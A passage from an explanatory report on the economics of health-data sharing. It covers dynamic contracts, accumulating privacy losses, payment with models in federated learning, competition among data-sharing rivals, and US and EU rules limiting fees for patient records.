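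Birch's cost has stayed the same in the example so far. In practice, it may rise if a specialist leaves or fall if new software makes the archive easier to search. Birch then knows less about its future costs, and a collector that can commit itself benefits.

| Chance that Birch's cost stays the same | Collector's profit, round two | Total over two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.67 | 133.33 |
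| 90% | 68.08 | 134.74 |
| 50% | 75 | 141.67 |

In the last row, Birch's present cost doesn't help predict its next one. For round two, Birch is therefore like a hospital that signs before examining its archive, and the collector can get the full-information amounts without giving up any expected rent. The collector then sacrifices detail to limit rents only in the first round.

For costs that persist to some degree, Battaglini, in *Long-Term Contracting with Markovian Consumers* (2005), shows how the loss fades over many rounds. The paper is about a seller and a customer whose tastes change, but the same reasoning applies to a collector and a hospital's costs. As soon as Birch reports a low cost, the collector orders the efficient amount from then on, even if the cost later rises. If Birch has reported a high cost in every round so far, its virtual cost in round *t* is

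2 + [(chance of a low cost after a low one − chance of a low cost after a high one) / chance of a high cost after a high one]^(*t* − 1).

If costs have a 90% chance of staying the same, the expression in square brackets is 0.8/0.9, or 0.889. The virtual cost falls from 3 in the first round to 2.62 in the fifth and 2.35 in the tenth, while the delivery rises from 11.11 units to 14.5 and then 18.2, approaching the efficient level of 25 units. If costs never change, the expression equals 1 and the delivery stays at 11.11 units, as it does when the one-round menu is repeated.

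Battaglini also finds that when types can change, even rarely, neither side would want to renegotiate the contract, provided a simple condition holds. When types are fixed, the best contract always leaves something to renegotiate, such as the larger order for a high-cost Birch.

When costs can lie anywhere in a range, the collector needs to know how much a small difference in a hospital's cost today affects its later costs. Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, call this effect an impulse response and use it to extend Myerson's method to many periods. Suppose each round's cost is 0.8 times the previous one plus a random amount. The impulse response is then 0.8 after one round and 0.64 after two. If first-round costs are uniform between 1 and 2, a hospital that starts at 1.5 has a virtual cost that exceeds its true cost by 0.5 in round one, 0.4 in round two and 0.32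 in round three.

The benefit depends on whether the collector can commit to future terms. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (Banchio and Yang, 2021) considers a seller that sets a price in each of two periods for a buyer whose valuation changes but tends to stay high if it was high before. The seller would like to promise a lower second price to a buyer who accepts the first, since this makes buyers with high valuations less reluctant to accept. But accepting suggests a high valuation, so the seller then wants to charge more in the second period. In the equilibria that Banchio and Yang consider plausible, the seller earns no more than it would by announcing both prices at the start. A collector has the same problem as a buyer of records. It would like to promise better future terms to a hospital that accepts a low price now, but accepting that price is evidence that the hospital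 would accept less.

### A guaranteed minimum for every round

Eldosouky and colleagues also extend their model of anonymised sharing to repeated rounds. The organisation with the highest *k* only breaks even under their reward rule, so they assume it will refuse to share unless a long-term contract guarantees it a minimum net gain in every round. Under their Theorem 2, the collector can benefit from offering this guarantee if its total is less than the collector's gain from the rounds the organisation would otherwise have missed.

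The theorem solves a very small problem. An organisation that is exactly indifferent to sharing will share if the collector adds one euro to its reward, which doesn't require a long-term contract. Such a contract would make more sense if hospitals had to invest in software before the first delivery, but the model doesn't include that cost.

The theorem also does not account for how including one organisation changes the other's reward. In the earlier example, the net cost equals *k*, and the rule pays a headline reward of 49 for both *k* = 3 and *k* = 7. If the collector drops the *k* = 7 organisation, the rule sets the other's reward at only 9. (The rule also fails to keep each organisation in its own contract, but this does not affect the point.) The collector's payoff is the dataset's worth minus the reward, divided by *k*.

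| Worth of each dataset | Payoff from both organisations | Payoff from *k* = 3 alone | Limit on the guarantee in Theorem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.3 | 30.3 | 7.3 |
| 200 | 71.9 | 63.7 | 21.6 |

When datasets are worth 100, the collector can spend up to 7.3 per round under the theorem to keep the *k* = 7 organisation, although it would be 6 better off without that organisation. Including both organisations benefits the collector only if a dataset is worth more than 142, but the theorem's formula gives a threshold of 49.

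Even at a worth of 200, the theorem's limit of 21.6 per round is too high. To leave the *k* = 7 organisation with one extra euro, the collector must raise its headline reward by 7. The ordering of rewards then raises the other organisation's headline reward by 7 too, and that organisation receives a third of the increase. A guarantee of one euro therefore costs the collector 3.33 euros. Including the *k* = 7 organisation gains the collector 8.2, so the largest guarantee it can afford is about 2.5 per round.

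In the repeated model, trust in the collector, γ, also changes. It moves halfway towards 1 after a round without a successful attack and halfway towards 0 after a round with one. Eldosouky and colleagues say that the rule punishes breaches more than it rewards protection, but this is true only if γ is above one half. From 0.8, a breach lowers it by 0.4 and a safe round raises it by 0.1. From 0.2, a breach lowers it by 0.1 and a safe round raises it by 0.4. The effect of a breach also fades quickly, however many patients it exposed. If a breach cuts trust from 1 to 0.5, six safe rounds bring it back above 0.99.

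The model's response to lost trust is also odd. The benefit from trust is γ*k*, so when γ falls, an organisation has less reason to choose a high *k*. In the simulation with data worth 10 and no attack, an organisation prefers *k* = 7 when γ is 1. If a breach halves γ, the organisation switches to *k* = 3, at least with the costs that best fit the paper's results. A real hospital would presumably remove more detail after a breach, or refuse to share.

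### Privacy losses accumulate

Even if costs were known, repeated sharing would be harder to price than repeated deliveries of other goods. *On Pricing Data Privacy* (Zhang and Zhu, 2021) studies a buyer that uses the same people's data several times under differential privacy. If each use has a privacy loss of ε, *k* uses have a combined loss of *k*ε. At an ε of 0.1, one patient's record can change the probability of an output by a factor of about 1.1 in a single monthly report and 3.3 over twelve reports.

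The losses add up only for patients whose records the collector uses more than once. A hospital that shares records from different patients each year does not expose anyone twice, but people with chronic liver disease will appear in many batches. Zhang and Zhu let data owners leave after any round, which prevents further losses but cannot undo earlier ones. The buyer's scheme includes a payment that influences whether owners stay and does not depend on what they report.

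For a fixed set of records, spreading the privacy loss over many releases gives a less accurate figure than using it all in one release. Suppose the noise in Birch's complication rate has a variance of 200, in suitable units, when ε is 0.1. If Birch publishes the rate twice with fresh noise, the average of the two figures has a variance of 100. One release with an ε of 0.2 would have the same total privacy loss but a variance of 50. If the same total were split equally over twelve releases, the variance of their average would be twelve times that of a single release.

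Something similar happens with *k*-anonymity. Suppose a 38-year-old is in Birch's file two years in a row. In the first year, her age group contains one patient with hepatitis B and one with cirrhosis. In the second year, Birch draws the age bands differently, and her group contains one patient with cirrhosis and one with fatty liver. Each file has *k* = 2, but someone who knows she is in both, and that her diagnosis hasn't changed, can conclude she has cirrhosis.

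Eldosouky and colleagues allow an attacker to link files from different organisations, but their repeated game includes only the files from the current round. A background-knowledge attack on a single file with *k* = 7 has a 6.8% chance of success under their breach formula. If the attacker could link five yearly files from the same hospital, and each counted like a file from another organisation, the chance would be 30%. A hospital may therefore need a higher *k* each year to maintain the same protection.

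Later batches may also be worth less to the collector. Suppose all batches are equally informative, and the collector's loss from errors in its test is 120 divided by the number of batches. Each batch costs Birch 5 to prepare. Each also has an ε of 0.1 for the same patients, and the harm to Birch is 100 times the square of the total ε across batches.

| Batch | Added worth to the collector | Preparation cost | Added privacy cost | Net gain |
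|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 60 | 5 | 3 | 52 |
| Third | 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Fourth | 10 | 5 | 7 | −2 |

With these figures, sharing should stop after the third batch. The one-round menu is then no longer the right contract to repeat, even for a collector that can commit itself. Birch should receive at least 8 for the second batch and 10 for the third, although the third is worth far less. But later batches are not always worth less. A second batch on the same patients shows how their disease developed, which no single batch can do, and a test that doctors use every day needs recent records.

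Broken promises are also harder to recognise when new records are worth less than earlier ones. If the collector offers Birch less next year, Birch cannot easily tell whether the new records add little or the collector has worked out that Birch's costs are low.

For records that already exist, a single sale avoids much of this trouble, because the collector has no later round in which to use what it learned. Li (2026), in *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment*, finds a related result for a broker selling data to a producer whose costs it doesn't know. The broker can make a new offer after each refusal, but the first sale ends the negotiation. If it can offer a full menu of datasets and prices, it sells at once and earns as much as if it could commit to its offers. If it can offer only one dataset at one price at a time, the outcome can range from an immediate sale at a low price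 to almost the profit it would earn with commitment. But Birch would still need a contract that covers next year to sell next year's patient records in advance.

### Finding the right reward by trial

A collector that deals with many hospitals in turn can also learn what price to offer. According to Eldosouky and colleagues, *Dynamic Privacy Pricing* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) studies a collector that deals with data owners one after another and proposes a way to find the best price. Its subtitle describes the method as a multi-armed bandit approach, a name that comes from the problem of a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them.

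In the earlier example, hospitals share a whole dataset at a cost of either 10 or 20, and each dataset is worth 24 to the collector. Offering 20 earns the collector 4 per hospital, because every hospital accepts. Offering 10 earns 14, but only from low-cost hospitals, so it is better when they make up more than 29% of the total. If the collector thinks the share of low-cost hospitals is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, offering 10 earns 4.2 per hospital on average, barely more than offering 20. If the collector knew the share, it would offer 20 in the first case and earn 4, and offer 10 in the second and earn 7, for an average of 5.5.

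The collector can learn what share of hospitals would accept 10 only by offering it, because every hospital accepts 20. One acceptance raises the probability that the share is 50% to 83%, and the expected profit from offering 10 to the next hospital rises to 6.1. One refusal lowers the probability to 36% and the expected profit to 3.4. After a refusal, a collector that looked only one hospital ahead would switch to 20 and learn nothing more. If a hundred hospitals were still to come, it would do better to try 10 a few more times. If hospitals' costs change over the years, the collector has to keep testing the lower reward occasionally.

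This works well if each hospital sells once. If the same hospitals return, a low-cost hospital loses nothing by refusing 10, which only covers its cost, and may get 20 next time. The collector would then underestimate the number of low-cost hospitals, because those that refuse 10 look like high-cost ones.

A payer may be able to learn about an organisation's costs from its repeated deliveries. In Venkitasubramaniam and Gupta's *Data-driven Contract Design*, a principal observes an agent's output many times but never the agent's effort or cost. Agents with lower costs produce more variable output. The principal first offers terms that everyone accepts, estimates the variability and then sets new terms based on that estimate. Over a finite number of rounds, some agents still earn a rent, but the average per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

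If variability is the same for all agents, low-cost agents can pretend to be high-cost indefinitely. With two types, one of which has half the other's cost for the same effort, the low-cost agent's rent per round falls only from 0.5 to 0.25, because it has to match the high-cost type's lower output. The direction of the link between cost and variability probably matters too. A hospital can add noise to precise records more easily than it can make noisy records precise. If the low-cost hospitals had the precise records, they could still pass for high-cost ones by adding noise.

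*A Renegotiable contract-theoretic incentive mechanism for Federated learning* (Tan, Tang and Yu, 2025) lets the collector revise contracts as it learns more about the organisations. In federated learning, organisations train a shared model on their own data and send the collector only model updates. The collector first treats all types as equally likely. After several rounds of training, it revises these probabilities and proposes new contracts, but the old contract stays in force unless both sides agree to change it. In tests on three datasets, the average improvement in utility over four earlier methods was up to 45.76% according to the abstract, but 32% according to the introduction.

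The right to keep the old contract protects an organisation from a cut in its reward, but it doesn't prevent the larger orders that a high-cost organisation would welcome. Tan and colleagues compare contracts within a single round, so their incentive constraint leaves out what an organisation could gain later by first posing as another type. In the two-round archive example, that gain would lead a low-cost Birch to choose the wrong contract, because it would earn 36.11 from the small one and 22.22 from the large one.

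## Can access to data or models replace money?

A collector can also pay organisations in kind, with a share of the pooled records or a model trained on them. Some organisations have little choice but to be paid this way because, as Hakim and colleagues point out, the law may restrict the sale of patient records. Once the collector has trained a model, another copy costs almost nothing.

The drug company Eli Lilly lets selected biotech companies use its TuneLab platform free of charge in return for training data, according to Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly invites biotechs to use its new AI platform*. TuneLab's models help to predict how candidate drugs will behave. Lilly started with 18 models and data that it values at more than $1 billion, Drug Discovery News reports in *Eli Lilly's new AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity*. TuneLab uses federated learning, so Lilly receives only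 model updates, which it combines into a better model for everyone, including itself. Goodwin's *Forces of Law 2026* (2026) lists such consortium agreements among the common structures for AI deals.

Copying a model costs nothing, so the collector saves no money by giving a hospital a worse one. It would do so only to influence what the hospital contributes. The hospital cannot know the reward's value when it signs, because a model trained on ten hospitals' records is worth more than one trained on two, and it doesn't yet know how many will join. If the hospitals compete, each one's records also improve the model that its rivals use against it.

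### What happens if everyone shares everything

Suppose two hospitals, Ash and Birch, each want to develop a liver test. Access to *t* batches of records is worth 20√*t* thousand euros to either hospital, whoever prepared them, and no patient appears twice. A batch costs Ash 1 thousand euros to prepare and Birch 2 thousand. Working alone, Ash prepares 100 batches and gains 100 thousand euros after costs, while Birch prepares 25 and gains 50 thousand.

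If the two hospitals agree to share everything, Birch stops preparing records, because Ash's 100 batches already give Birch more than the 25 it was willing to pay for. Ash still prepares 100, so the hospitals now have 100 batches between them instead of 125. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, prove that this happens generally when everyone gets the full model regardless of what they contribute. Only the organisation with the lowest cost collects data, and it collects no more than it would have alone. If a problem is too expensive for any single organisation to tackle, nobody collects anything.

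### A weaker model for those who contribute less

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is to make the accuracy of each organisation's model depend on its contribution. For Birch, the rule works as follows.

1. For up to 25 batches, the amount it would prepare anyway, Birch gets a model trained only on its own records.
2. For each further batch, the collector raises the model's value to Birch by slightly more than 2, the cost of the batch.
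3. This continues until Birch has the best model that the pool can produce.

The collector can weaken a model by training it on part of the data or by adding noise. With a matching rule for Ash, Ash supplies 400 batches and Birch 225. Both receive the full model, worth 500 to each, so the collector never has to weaken either model. But Ash has spent 400 and Birch 450, which leaves them with gains of 100 and 50, the same as if they had worked alone. The collector has used the entire benefit of cooperation to obtain extra records. Karimireddy and colleagues see the model's end users as the beneficiaries.

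To set these rules, the collector must know each hospital's costs. Suppose other hospitals supply 400 batches, and the collector knows only that Birch's cost is either 1 or 2. If it knew which, it would get 500 batches from Birch at the low cost or 225 at the high cost. Because it doesn't, Birch could have the low cost but claim the high one, supply 225 batches and gain 275 instead of 100. The collector's best response depends on how likely Birch is to have the low cost.

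| Chance of a low cost | Terms for a high-cost Birch | Terms for a low-cost Birch | Gain of a low-cost Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 batches for a model worth 150 | 500 batches for a model worth 600 | 100 |
| 20% | 225 batches for a model worth 500 | The same | 275 |

In the first row, the collector gives a high-cost Birch a model worth 150, even though the best model from that pool would be worth 424 and cost nothing to copy. The better model would tempt a low-cost Birch to contribute less. In the second row, a low-cost Birch earns an information rent of 175, which takes the form of records it does not have to supply. (Karimireddy and colleagues' formula implies that the rent disappears once the chance of a low cost reaches one in three. In this example it disappears only at 40%. The formula uses the whole of the high cost where it should use the difference between the two costs.)

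### A menu of models

*Paid with Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) works out the best menu when the collector also does not know what the pool will contain. The collector knows how many organisations will take part and how likely each cost is, but not how many have low costs, so it cannot promise a model of a particular accuracy. One solution is to promise each cost type a fixed fraction of the best model's value. Suppose the best model will be worth 60 or 80, with equal odds, and a high-cost hospital needs a reward worth 35 on average. The collector promises it half, and the hospital gets a model worth 30 or 40.

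If the collector knew every organisation's costs, it would give them all the best model and ask each for as much data as it was willing to supply. When costs are private, the collector offers a menu like the cash menus for Birch's archive, but with better models instead of larger payments. The lowest-cost type must get the best model, and the highest-cost type does no better than it would alone. When high costs are likely, the collector more often offers all types the same contract.

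Wang and colleagues also simulate pools of ten participants, each with one of five possible costs per unit of data. In one simulation, data are so expensive that nobody would train a model alone, yet under the contract every type gets a reasonably accurate one. In another, data cost the highest-cost type 500 times as much per unit as the lowest-cost type. The highest-cost type supplies 104.3 units and receives a model worth 52.2, which Wang and colleagues present as evidence that small players can gain. The participant gets a model it could not have afforded alone, but it gains almost nothing, because at 0.5 per unit its data cost 52.15.

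### Swapping records one for one

Hakim and colleagues propose a simpler rule, in which each pair of organisations exchanges equal numbers of records, up to the smaller of their two contributions. If Ash prepares 50 batches and Birch prepares 30, each gives the other 30.

As long as Birch has prepared fewer batches than Ash, each batch it adds gives it access to another from Ash. Each batch that Birch gains access to therefore costs it 1 instead of 2, so it keeps preparing batches until it has access to 100, 50 of its own and 50 from Ash. Ash also stops at 50, because it would get nothing in return for another batch, which would be worth slightly less than it cost.

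Birch no longer benefits from free-riding. If it prepared only 25 batches, it would have access to 50, and its gain would fall from 100 to 91. If it prepared none, it would have access to none. If the hospitals shared everything instead and Ash had prepared 50 batches, Birch could gain 141 without preparing any.

| Arrangement | Ash prepares | Birch prepares | Ash has access to | Birch has access to | Ash's gain | Birch's gain |
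|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 100 | 25 | 100 | 25 | 100 | 50 |
| Sharing everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Accuracy tied to contribution | 400 | 225 | 625 | 625 | 100 | 50 |
| One-for-one exchange | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 150 | 100 |

One-for-one exchange is the only arrangement in the table that benefits both hospitals, but it produces far less data than tying accuracy to contribution. The incentive to prepare data grows with the number of members, because a hospital can get one batch from every partner for each batch it shares. Ten hospitals with Birch's costs would prepare only 25 batches in total if they shared everything, while under one-for-one exchange each would prepare 250 and have access to 2,500.

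Hakim and colleagues prove that, under their rule, no other set of contributions would make one member better off without hurting another, but a different rule could. For example, if a contract required 100 batches from Ash and 75 from Birch and gave both hospitals all 175, Ash would gain 165 and Birch 115. But whoever wrote that contract would have to know both hospitals' costs and be able to enforce the amounts.

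An organiser can also ask members about their costs and needs, then tell each how much data to collect. Answering honestly is in members' interest if the organiser excludes anyone who delivers less than the recommended amount and gives no credit for anything above it. Without this enforcement, a member can gain by lying. Suppose one hospital needs 10 records for a result worth 100, another needs 8 for a result worth 20, and each record costs 1 to collect. If both are honest, the organiser recommends that the first collect 6 and the second 4, and the first gains 94. If the first claims to have no use for data, the organiser tells the second to collect all 8 itself. The first then collects 5, swaps them for 5 of the second hospital's records, and gains 95.

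### When the members are rivals

None of these schemes accounts for the harm a better-informed competitor can do. *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* (2026) points out that a firm may also benefit from its rivals' disclosures without contributing anything.

Colin-Mourre and colleagues design a contract that leaves competitors' relative market shares unchanged. The firm with the most records receives everyone else's. Each other firm receives just enough records to raise its precision (the chance that a visitor buys) by the same percentage.

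In the earlier example, two firms had precisions of 0.8 and 0.6. Suppose they have 4,000 and 1,500 records, and that a firm with *n* records has a precision of *n*/(*n* + 1,000). Access to all 5,500 records would raise the larger firm's precision by 5.8%, to 0.846. The smaller firm would need only 237 more records for the same percentage rise.

| | Larger firm's precision | Larger firm's sales, share of all visitors | Smaller firm's precision | Smaller firm's sales, share of all visitors |
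|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.800 | 45.7% | 0.600 | 25.7% |
| Sharing everything | 0.846 | 42.3% | 0.846 | 42.3% |
| Equal-gain contract | 0.846 | 48.4% | 0.635 | 27.2% |

The larger firm would refuse full sharing but would accept the equal-gain contract. The smaller firm gives up 1,500 records in exchange for 237 and still sells more than before.

Neither firm gains by hiding records. If the larger firm declares only 3,000, it still receives the same 1,500. But the exchange then appears to raise its precision by 9%, so the smaller firm is entitled to a 9% rise too and receives 395 records instead of 237. If the smaller firm hides 500 of its records, it receives only 87 and its sales fall to 26.0%. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that a firm does best by declaring all its records, whatever the other firms declare, provided that each extra record adds less precision than the one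 before.

In a test on hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia, the contract raised simulated firms' profits by between 8% and 68%, with the largest gains where predictions were difficult and firms had similar amounts of data. The measured precision curves did not quite meet the condition for the proof, but a single firm could gain at most 0.04% by under-declaring its data. When two firms both under-declared, one of them could gain up to 1.4%. The contract also requires an estimate of precision for every possible amount of data, which means training many models.

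Real competitors have shared records on similar terms. *How Voluntary Information Sharing Systems Form* (Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland, 2021) studies 218 lenders that joined PayNet, an American credit bureau for equipment loans, between 2001 and 2014. Lenders that join must hand over their past and current contracts. Lenders joined sooner if their own borrowers already switched lenders often, since they had less of an advantage to protect. They also joined sooner if borrowers rarely switched in the markets they hoped to enter. Small, specialised lenders joined later.

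As PayNet grew, lenders outside it lost borrowers and market share, which eventually pushed them to join. Each new member increased these losses for the lenders still outside, so the bureau could attract them without improving its offer. A lender that joined may therefore have been worse off than if PayNet had never existed.

British lenders also limit what members may do with shared data. Under their *Principles of Reciprocity* (2018), a lender receives the same level of data as it contributes and must never use shared data to target another specific member's customers. Hospitals could adopt a similar rule against using pooled records to recruit one another's patients.

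### How hidden quality can empty a pool

Many of these designs count records but ignore who supplies them, and *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) also identifies this weakness. *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* (Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) describes organisations that want a model of the same population but hold records that represent it with varying accuracy. Poor records bias the shared model, and only the organisation that holds them knows how poor they are.

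If the collector knew the quality of everyone's records, it would admit all the organisations but train the model only on the best data. It would ask contributors with better records to supply fewer, because they gain less from the pool and would otherwise leave. If it has to rely on what organisations declare, every contributor claims the highest quality so that it can supply fewer records. The collector then has to treat them all alike, and those with good records lose the reduced requirement that kept them in.

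Suppose a user's loss from a model's bias is 0 if the model is trained on records from Birch hospital, 4 if they are from Ash and 10 if they are from Cedar. A pooled model's bias is the average of its members' biases. Random error adds a further loss of 6 with data from one hospital, 4.2 with two and 3.5 with three. Each hospital supplies the same number of records whether it joins the pool or works alone.

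| Members of the pool | Loss for each member | Loss for the best member if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Birch, Ash and Cedar | 8.2 | Birch: 6 |
| Ash and Cedar | 11.2 | Ash: 10 |
| Cedar | 16 | – |

Birch leaves first because its own model is better than the shared one. Its departure lowers the pool's average quality, and Ash leaves too. Cedar's loss is then 16, about twice what it would have been if all three had stayed. Capitaine and colleagues prove that when the collector relies on declarations, the pool ends up either empty or containing only the organisation with the worst data.

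With cash, the collector could make honesty in every organisation's interest by basing payments on each organisation's effect on the others. However, at least one organisation would have to receive money, and a collector that can offer only models has no equivalent, because it can weaken an organisation's model but can't make it better than the best one available.

Capitaine and colleagues also offer a solution without cash. The collector takes a small sample from each organisation, estimates its quality and bases the required contribution on that estimate. For yes-or-no predictions, the collector can reverse the answers in a hospital's sample, mix in some trusted records and train a model on the mixture. If the hospital's records resemble the trusted ones, the reversed answers contradict the trusted answers and no model fits both, so a good fit shows that the hospital's records differ. With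 this test, full membership is very likely to be an equilibrium, but the collector needs trusted records from the right population.

### How payment in kind compares with cash

Data or models can replace money only for hospitals that have a use for them, whereas a cash offer excludes hospitals whose costs exceed the payment. In an earlier example, the collector needed Cedar's file to correct an error in Birch's blood values, but Cedar had no liver patients, so even a very accurate liver test would not compensate it for its work. One-for-one exchange also offers little to a small hospital, because a hospital with five batches can get at most five from each partner. But a hospital too expensive to buy from may still join in return for a weaker model, which the collector can copy for free.

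Paying organisations with access to data or models may also deter the first ones from joining. *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing* (2025) argues that those who join early take more risk and so need a more valuable reward. If a hospital is paid in cash on delivery, its payment does not depend on who joins later.

The data need checking under either kind of reward. Organisations can duplicate records to earn a better model, just as they can to earn more money. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) describes how an organisation can also add noise to the data it submits so that others cannot benefit from them. A hospital that sells to a drug company for cash has little reason to do this, but one that pools data with its rivals does, because it keeps the clean originals. All four reward designs assume that the submitted records are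 genuine. Colin-Mourre and colleagues rely on a central pool to stop firms from declaring records they do not have, but the pool would also have to detect invented records.

Receiving a model instead of cash also gives the hospital more to check, because it has to test the model. If the model is weak, the hospital may struggle to tell whether the cause is its own small contribution or a broken promise by the collector. Rewards that depend on contribution also fail if members share their models with each other. If Ash gave Birch a copy of the full model, Birch would have no reason to contribute.

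Privacy losses depend on what the members receive. A cash sale gives the records to one buyer, while a one-for-one exchange among ten hospitals can give each record to up to nine others, any of which could leak it. Federated learning leaves the records where they are, although the model may still reveal something about them. Differential privacy can limit that risk, but the privacy losses add up if the collector trains a separate model on the same patients for each level of contribution. The collector can avoid this by training one protected model and giving weakened copies to members who contribute less.

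Whether a hospital receives cash or a model, its patients bear most of the privacy loss. Karimireddy and colleagues allow an organisation's cost per record to include its own privacy risk, but their rule is designed to extract as much data as possible. In the example of Ash and Birch, the two hospitals would prepare 125 batches for their own use if they worked alone. Under the rule, they prepare 625 and supply all of them to the pool, but neither gains anything it could use to compensate its patients.

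## What do laws and actual payments look like beside the theory?

In the theory so far, the collector can offer any reward that a hospital would accept. For identifiable patient records, American law often limits the reward to the hospital's costs, and European law will soon set a similar limit for many health records. These limits rule out the information rent that leads a low-cost hospital to reveal that its costs are low.

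### Selling patient records in the United States

HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, forbids hospitals and insurers from selling identifiable patient information without the patient's signed authorisation. Federal regulations (eCFR) define a sale as any disclosure for which they directly or indirectly receive remuneration from the recipient. Disclosures for research are exempt if the only remuneration is a "reasonable cost-based fee" for preparing and sending the records.

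The health department's *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (Federal Register, 2013) explains that the fee may cover labour, materials, overhead and related capital costs, but not profit. Licences and leases also count as sales.

Remuneration includes benefits in kind. Computers that a collector lends a hospital solely to prepare and send the records count as payment only if the hospital keeps them. Some organisations had warned the department that a broad definition would discourage hospitals from contributing to shared databases in return for using the combined data. For identifiable records, then, giving a hospital data or a model in return seems to face the same limit as paying it cash.

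The limit does not apply to properly de-identified records. Removing 18 identifiers, such as names and email addresses, is one way to meet the de-identification standard, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*. A deal like the Shandong hospital's sale of de-identified histories could therefore be made in the United States at any price.

### Compulsory sharing in Europe

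The European Health Data Space is an EU system for reusing health records in research, innovation and policy. Most of its rules on reuse apply from 26 March 2029, according to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Hospitals will then have to supply records when a national *health data access body* requests them for an approved user. A hospital that deliberately withholds records or misses the deadline, normally three months, risks a daily fine. A hospital that breaches its duties can also be fined up to €10 million or, for a company, 2% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. Each country decides whether these larger fines can apply to public bodies.

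This removes the hospital's participation constraint, because the hospital must share even if it ends up worse off. Patients, who had no say in the earlier contracts, can opt out.

The user pays a fee in proportion to the cost of making the data available. Part of it may compensate the hospital for compiling and preparing the records, based on the hospital's own estimate. If the hospital and the user cannot agree on the fee within a month of the permit, the access body may set it. *D4.1 Guideline for health data access bodies on fees and penalties* (Baussand, Valieri and colleagues, 2026), which is not binding, recommends excluding the cost of collecting data for medical care and anything that public money has already covered.

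The EU's Data Act already applies to another kind of compulsory sharing. If Birch uses a networked blood analyser and asks the manufacturer to pass the machine's data to a company, the manufacturer generally has to comply but may charge the company. Under Article 9 of the act, also on EUR-Lex, the charge must be reasonable and non-discriminatory, and it may include a margin and reflect investment in collecting the data. Small and medium-sized firms and non-profit research organisations pay at most the cost of making the data available, unless they belong to a larger group. Article 9 has applied since 12 September 2025, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 9 Data Act*. Article 9 does not cover a voluntary sale of Birch's own archive.

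| | US research exception | European Health Data Space | Data Act, larger companies | Data Act, smaller firms and non-profit research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies | Now | From March 2029 | Now | Now |
| Holder may refuse | Yes | No | No | No |
| Payment for preparing and sending data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Profit margin | No | No | Yes | No |

The details of the Data Act are still developing. The European Commission invited comments on the draft *Guidelines for reasonable compensation* until 20 February 2026. The draft repeats the cost-only limit for smaller firms and non-profit research. The law firm Freshfields reads it as counting only costs that are necessary and incremental, meaning they arise only because of the sharing. Osborne Clarke's *Data Act* (2025) marks up amendments to the act proposed in November 2025, so parties to a new contract should check the current wording.

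### What a cost-only limit does to a menu

Suppose a collector wants identifiable laboratory records from a hospital for research. A full file, with every test result, is worth €60,000 to the collector, and a basic file, with only the latest results, is worth €30,000. The hospital's software is equally likely to be modern or old, and only the hospital knows which.

| Hospital's software | Cost of a basic file | Cost of a full file |
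|---|---|---|
| Modern | 8 | 20 |
| Old | 16 | 44 |

If the collector knew the hospital's costs, it would always buy the full file, earning 40 from a modern hospital or 16 from one with old software, an average of 28. If it does not know the costs and the law sets no limit, it does best by offering 28 for a full file and 16 for a basic one. A modern hospital would earn 8 from either contract and supplies the full file, while an old-software hospital supplies the basic one. The collector then earns 23 on average.

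Under a cost-only limit, a modern hospital can be paid only its cost of 20 for the full file, so it earns nothing. It could still earn 8 from the basic contract by claiming to have old software. That would also break the rule, because the basic file costs it only 8, but the collector cannot tell without checking the hospital's accounts. If the hospital does this, the collector gets a basic file from either type of hospital and earns 14.

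Every other menu has the same problem. If old-software hospitals supply any records and recover their costs, a modern hospital can supply the same records and make a profit. The collector therefore has to buy only from modern hospitals if it wants to pay nobody more than cost without relying on audits or honesty. Likewise, with a continuous range of costs, rents can be zero only if every type except the one with the lowest costs delivers nothing.

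| Arrangement | Modern hospital | Old-software hospital | Collector's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal limit | Full file for 28 | Basic file for 16 | 23 |
| Cost only, with free and perfect audits | Full file for 20 | Full file for 44 | 28 |
| Cost only, no audits, claims up to 44 accepted | Full file for 44 | Full file for 44 | 16 |
| Cost only, no audits, at most 20 for a full file and no basic file | Full file for 20 | Nothing | 20 |

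The limit therefore helps a collector that can verify costs and hurts one that cannot. In the third row, a modern hospital receives 24 above its cost, three times its rent without the limit.

### Checking the costs

Audits can be worthwhile even when they cost money. Suppose the collector audits every claim of 44 and each audit costs 6. Half of all hospitals make that claim honestly, so audits cost an average of 3 per hospital. The collector then earns 25, still more than it would from the unrestricted menu.

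The payer can audit less often if false claims lead to a fine. A modern hospital gains 24 by claiming a cost of 44. If an audit makes it repay the 24 and pay a fine of 96, checking one claim in five is enough to remove the expected gain. In the European Health Data Space, fines of up to €10 million apply to breaches of a hospital's duties to supply and describe its data, but they don't expressly cover inflated cost estimates. Member states have to set the penalties for other infringements.

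The British trials that logged the work of anonymising their data show that staff hours are fairly easy to record. Establishing whether those hours were necessary is harder. A modern hospital could really spend 44 by assigning too many people to the job, and its accounts would be accurate. Baussand and colleagues recommend published price lists and cost simulators, which could help an access body spot an unusually expensive estimate.

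The Data Act makes some of this checking easier because it requires the holder to disclose how it calculated its charge, in enough detail for the recipient to assess it. But a recipient that learns the holder's costs this year can use them to bargain next year, which brings back the ratchet effect.

A permitted margin could cover the information rent. In the example, the modern hospital needs 8 on top of a cost of 20, a margin of 40%, and it is unclear whether that would count as reasonable. A fixed percentage would work badly because the higher-cost hospital would earn more. At 10%, the modern hospital would earn 2 on a full file and the old-software hospital would earn 4.4.

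### The costs that the fee leaves out

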